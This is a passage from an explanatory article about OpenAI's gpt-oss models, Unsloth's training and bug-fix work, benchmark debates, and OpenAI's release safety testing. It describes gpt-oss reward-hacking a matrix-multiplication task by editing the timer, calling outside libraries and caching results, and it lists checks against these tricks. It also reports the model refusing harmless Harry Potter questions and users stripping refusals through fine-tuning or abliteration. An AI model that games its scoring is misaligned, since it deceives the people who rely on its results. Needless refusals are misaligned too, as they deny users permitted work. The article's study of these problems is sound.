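| 16,384 | 54.0 | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| 32,768 | 63.7 | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| 61,234 | 80.0 | out of memory | out of memory | – |

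The Hans advertised more than 50% less memory, but no row of the table shows that saving. They also advertised contexts more than 8 times as long. QLoRA achieves this, with 81,000 tokens compared with 9,000, but bfloat16 LoRA, the method in the table, gives a little under 7 times as many. That is still a large improvement for training on long documents. With short examples, Unsloth's attention method saved almost no memory.

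Hugging Face later narrowed the gap. In early 2026, Unsloth compared its software with versions 4 and 5 of Transformers, again using bfloat16 LoRA on gpt-oss-20b. At 1,024 tokens, version 4 used 89.8 GB, version 5 used 43.9 GB and Unsloth used 40.9 GB. At 8,192 tokens, Unsloth used 36% less memory than version 5 and was 7 times as fast. Unsloth says it worked with Hugging Face on the faster training of experts, and it thanks Vasily Kuznetsov, of the torchao project, for helping to make this work on the T4. By then Unsloth had also reduced its minimum memory for gpt-oss-20b to 12.8 GB.

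### Getting the trained model out

At first, people who trained gpt-oss with Unsloth's QLoRA method could run the result only in Unsloth. *Extra*, a fine-tuning tutorial tested on a 32 GB virtual GPU, describes a model that trained and merged successfully but failed to convert to GGUF, the format used to run models on ordinary computers.

Unsloth removed the restriction on 28 August. Its software now unpacks the original MXFP4 weights, adds the trained matrices and saves the result in 16 bits so other programs can use it. A later option saves directly to MXFP4, which Unsloth says takes up to 75% less disk space. The calculated savings for the two whole models are 67% and 72%.

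Returning trained weights to 4 bits can undo some of the training. If training moves an expert's weight from 3 to 3.2 and the block's scale stays the same, MXFP4 rounds it back to 3. NVIDIA recommends converting the model to 16 bits, fine-tuning it, and then training it further with the 4-bit rounding included, so that it adapts to the loss of precision. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that this improves accuracy after compression but does not make training cheaper. Rounding should not undo the training of models where only the attention layers changed, as in Maeda's test, because OpenAI left those layers out of MXFP4.

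### Repairs in 2026

In *gpt-oss MXFP4*, a proposed change to Unsloth's code, Han describes two of the new faults in version 5 of Transformers. The new loader could skip a step that rearranges the MXFP4 weights for the GPU, so the model appeared to load but crashed on first use. When a user asked for 16-bit weights instead, the library returned the experts' matrices with rows and columns swapped.

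The swapped matrices were the more dangerous fault for gpt-oss-20b. Its down projections are square, 2,880 by 2,880, so a swapped one still has the right shape and produces wrong answers without causing an error. Han's first repair checked the shapes, so it missed these matrices. Two automated code reviewers pointed this out, and a later version fixed it. Before that fix, Han had reported that the old and new libraries gave identical, coherent output in tests that unpacked the weights to 16 bits. He did not explain how the output could match if these matrices were still swapped.

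After a crash on a B200, a newer Nvidia GPU, Han wrongly concluded that the MXFP4 kernels worked only on the H100's generation and made the software unpack the weights to 16 bits on all other GPUs. T4 owners would have lost the memory savings that let them run the model at all. Han then traced the crash to the skipped loading step and removed the restriction. Han tested the fix on a B200 but had no access to a T4, A100 or H100. An automated review approved the change on 4 May 2026, but the change remained open afterwards.

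In an earlier proposal from February, *ROCm* (danielhanchen, 2026), Han first made every AMD GPU load gpt-oss in bfloat16, then limited this to the ones that could not use the 4-bit copies. An automated reviewer warned that the first version could silently replace a user's fine-tuned model with OpenAI's original. Another developer, GoldenGrapeGentleman, reused part of the work and completed short training runs of both gpt-oss models on AMD's MI355X.

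## Han's judgement of gpt-oss and the case for open weights

Most of Daniel Han's public statements about gpt-oss are about repairs and training methods. His fullest known opinion of the models is a short comment he posted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in late September 2025. He is not known to have commented on OpenAI's decision to return to open weights.

### Han's opinion and the case against it

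In the Hacker News discussion of a new Unsloth release for gpt-oss, the user Der_Einzige praised Unsloth but asked what the point was, since gpt-oss was "pretty bad" compared with the latest models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Han answered that in Unsloth's tests it was "a truly powerful model", especially the 120b version. He called it "extremely popular in western enterprises" because it came from OpenAI, reasoned well at high effort and had a "censored nature", presumably meaning that companies like a cautious model. He also thought people underused its ability to search the web and call tools while reasoning.

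Han gave no test results or usage figures. He hears from many people who run these models, but Unsloth also gains when they choose a model it supports. Another commenter, stingraycharles, agreed that OpenAI's name matters but said businesses often pick a model because OpenAI made it, "not necessarily because it's the best".

Der_Einzige replied to another defender of gpt-oss with benchmark scores. On LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, gpt-oss-120b ranked 53rd and gpt-oss-20b ranked 69th. DeepSeek V3.1 ranked 9th, more than 60 points ahead. Under the standard Elo formula, a 60-point lead means winning about 59% of votes, so the gap is smaller than the ranks suggest. On LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests, Der_Einzige reported 54.6 for gpt-oss, 63.7 for Qwen3 32B and 70.8 for DeepSeek V3.1 in reasoning mode.

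The defender, vlovich123, objected that a fair comparison needs models with similar running costs. Qwen3 32B is dense and uses about nine times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-20b. But another user pointed to two Qwen mixture-of-experts models with only about 3 billion active parameters, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which ranked 17th and 33rd on LMArena. vlovich123 replied that both came out after gpt-oss, but the 30B model can't have, since AI News (2025) reports that Reddit users were already comparing it with gpt-oss on 6 August. The critics therefore had the stronger argument about LMArena, although votes on everyday chat may undervalue a model that OpenAI built mainly for reasoning.

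Han listed the model's caution as an attraction, but others found it a nuisance. A developer called corlinp tried gpt-oss in a guessing game, but it refused to answer questions about Harry Potter on copyright grounds. Another user suggested forcing the replies into a fixed JSON format, which removes most needless refusals. But corlinp doubted this would help, because the game has to tell players when they break its rules, and the model confused the game's rules with its own.

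Der_Einzige also doubted that most people need fine-tuning, arguing that their data is usually worse than the original training data, so the model forgets more than it learns. Der_Einzige thought they would do better with retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Han replied that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of example answers, needs no dataset. He suggested using it for trading strategies, drug candidates and decryption, but gave no results. When others challenged the decryption example, he said that people were only trying it on simple old ciphers and that he should have written "security".

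KronisLV gave a more concrete answer. They ran a Qwen coding model for developers and found its Latvian unusable because it chose odd words and got the accents wrong. Retrieval can supply facts, but it can't make a model fluent in a language it has only partly learned.

### How much did faulty software matter?

One commenter in the thread blamed much of the bad press on "poor implementations" of gpt-oss. Some evidence supports this. Zvi quotes Havard Ihle, who tested the models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Ihle ran them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, first letting it choose the host, which was mostly Groq, and then using Fireworks.

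| Model | Automatic choice of host | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.0% | 35.9% |

Changing the host affected scores about as much as changing the model's size, and the small model on Fireworks slightly outscored the large one on the automatic setting. Willison (2025) noted that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also found inconsistent results for gpt-oss-120b across hosts that August.

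Han made a broader version of this argument in a conference talk, *Special topics in Kernels, RL, Reward Hacking in Agents* (2026). He said that hosting companies compete on speed, neglect accuracy and give open models "a bad name". In his example, the open model GLM 5.2 scored from 62.4% to 76.4% depending on the host. Han listed gpt-oss among models that had bugs, and recommended downloading weights and running them in llama.cpp. He also criticised companies for waiting a week after a release for fixes, since some bugs appear only when many people use a model. Asked which benchmarks to trust, he answered "None of them" and suggested trying the models instead.

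Hosting faults can't explain all the poor results. OpenAI itself reported that gpt-oss-20b scored only 6.7% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Zvi quotes a critic who said two models of similar size, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, scored between 10% and 12%. Several others suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss mostly on synthetic text, written by other models, and had therefore left out much ordinary knowledge.

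The first outside evaluations were mixed. On 6 August 2025, Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison, called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model. It ranked the model ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. Both Chinese models are much larger, and R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b. On Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 41.8%, while R1 scored 56.9% and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, scored 59.1%. AI News reported that result two days before Unsloth published its template corrections, so a faulty set-up may have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score.

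Some experienced users were more positive. Willison wrote in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* that he had not expected open-weight models of this size to come near o4-mini and o3-mini. The programmer Taelin, also quoted by Zvi, got "very decisive results" in favour of gpt-oss-120b over Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3. Han's praise is fair if it refers to reasoning at low cost, but it is hard to defend as a description of the models' general knowledge.

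### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Unsloth's release notes, *September 2025 v3* (2025), announced support for reinforcement learning on gpt-oss. In this method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Han wrote on Hacker News that the main goal of the release was to show how to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task.

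In Unsloth's example, gpt-oss-20b has to write a Python function that multiplies two matrices quickly. A typical answer rearranges the second matrix so that its columns are easy to read, then multiplies and adds the numbers in pairs. The software runs each function and scores it, using four reward functions in the current version of Unsloth's *gpt-oss Reinforcement Learning*. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

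advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 10, 2, 2 and −2, the mean is 3 and the advantages are about 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.1. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. It does this even if the first answer scored 10 by setting the timer to zero, because the method uses only the score. If all four scores are the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the answers.

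Unsloth saw gpt-oss edit the timing function, hand the work to other libraries and store results for reuse. AI Engineer's *What an AI Score Actually Measures* (2026), a written version of Han's talk, lists checks that would catch each of these:

| Cheat | Why it scores well | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the timer | The recorded time falls | Keep the timer out of the generated code's reach |
| Calling another library | Existing fast code does the work | Inspect the code for forbidden libraries |
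| Storing results | Later runs only look up an answer | Make sure that every timed run repeats the calculation |

Checking that the answer is correct does not solve the problem by itself. In the talk, Han described a program that replaced both input matrices with zeros, which made the correct answer trivial. Another, in a programming competition, computed all fifteen results during the first call and returned the stored results in later calls. It passed the correctness test, but the later timings measured only how fast it could look up an answer.

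Unsloth reports that after its countermeasures the model wrote "genuinely optimized matrix multiplication kernels, not clever cheats", though it uses "kernels" loosely, since the functions were in plain Python. The main figures in Unsloth's announcement are for training speed, memory use and context length. The model generated about 21 tokens per second, which the company called three times as fast as any other implementation, with half the memory and contexts eight times as long. Speed matters because the model has to write many answers during training, and vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, did not yet support this kind of training for gpt-oss. These figures don't show how often the model cheated before and after the countermeasures, or how much faster its functions became.

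gpt-oss may need such countermeasures more than some other models. The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, gpt-oss models that had learned to cheat through fine-tuning carried the habit over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. That makes gpt-oss useful for studying reward hacking, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to train it on a real task with an imperfect scoring rule.

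OpenAI's gpt-oss repository contains a notebook that uses Unsloth and GRPO to train gpt-oss to play the number puzzle 2048. Unsloth's *Tutorial* links to the notebook.

### Why OpenAI released the weights

In early 2025, soon after the success of DeepSeek's open models, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. Altman replied, in a comment Willison reproduces, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. At the launch in August, Altman argued that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, and mentioned privacy, new research and the value of an American alternative "based on democratic values".

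OpenAI may also have released gpt-oss to hold back competitors. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a small model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quotes it. It shows that the company's leaders had seen open weights as a way to hold back competitors, but it predates gpt-oss by almost three years and concerns a different model, so it doesn't prove why OpenAI acted in 2025.

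The release also carried a risk that OpenAI does not face with ChatGPT. OpenAI can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals. OpenAI therefore carried out this attack itself before the release. Its staff first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own training software and assumed that an attacker would be skilled and have plenty of computing power.

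OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach "High", the level of dangerous capability at which its safety policy calls for special caution, in either biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the deliberately harmful version.

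Outside reviewers mostly approved of the method but disagreed about the remaining risk. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but thought the release made the world safer on balance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the fine-tuning test and the outside feedback. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once promised such rigorous testing for all its frontier models, then broken the promise and quietly removed it.

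Zvi accepted the two-part test as reasonable but noticed a weakness in the comparison with other open models. If every developer is allowed to match what others have already released, each release can raise the level a little and so justify the next. He also thought one of the biology results looked like a substantial jump. He called the release "a huge mistake" mainly because he thought Chinese companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's visible reasoning and catch up faster.

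### Cheap fine-tuning and misuse

Unsloth's low-memory training lets many more people retrain the model, including people who want to remove its refusals. It does not give an attacker more than OpenAI assumed in its test, which already allowed for a large budget. Users can also remove refusals without training, through a technique called abliteration, in which they find the part of the model's internal calculations linked to refusing and suppress it. One commenter in the Hacker News thread reported that an altered copy of gpt-oss-20b gave detailed instructions for making an illegal drug.

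Han knew that such versions were popular. In early 2026, danielhanchen posted on Hugging Face to celebrate more than 100,000 published models trained with Unsloth, and listed an abliterated gpt-oss among the most popular. Han thought the model's caution attracted companies, but many other users evidently wanted to remove it.

Han came closest to addressing misuse in the 2026 talk, when someone asked whether fears about open models were overblown. He answered "somewhat", but said the risk was not zero. He accepted that a person could use an open model to find and exploit software faults, but doubted that many people had the infrastructure to do so on a large scale. He also said that some closed companies wanted to shut down open models, and that it made sense for a government to delay powerful models to protect critical infrastructure. He did not discuss fine-tuning that removes refusals,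 either in that answer or in the Hacker News thread.

### gpt-oss in late 2026

More than a year after its release, gpt-oss is no longer among the leading open-weight models. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, was already describing "Qwen's dominance" in Interconnects' *The State of Open Models* (2025). When an audience member asked Han in mid-2026 about open models for consumer GPUs, he named versions of Qwen3.6, Gemma and GLM 4.7 Flash as probably the most popular, and did not mention gpt-oss.

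The newest release in Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026), dated 4 December, supports Qwen4 35B-A3B. That model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, slightly fewer than gpt-oss-20b, but it accepts images and has a context of 1 million tokens. gpt-oss handles only text, up to 128,000 tokens, according to *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*. Its remaining advantages are that it runs on modest hardware and that Unsloth was still improving its training support in 2026.

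OpenAI has continued to support open weights publicly. In 2026 it signed an open letter in their favour with Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than a hundred other companies, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The same article reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, OpenAI could find it much harder than it did with gpt-oss to keep a future open model below its own cybersecurity limit.
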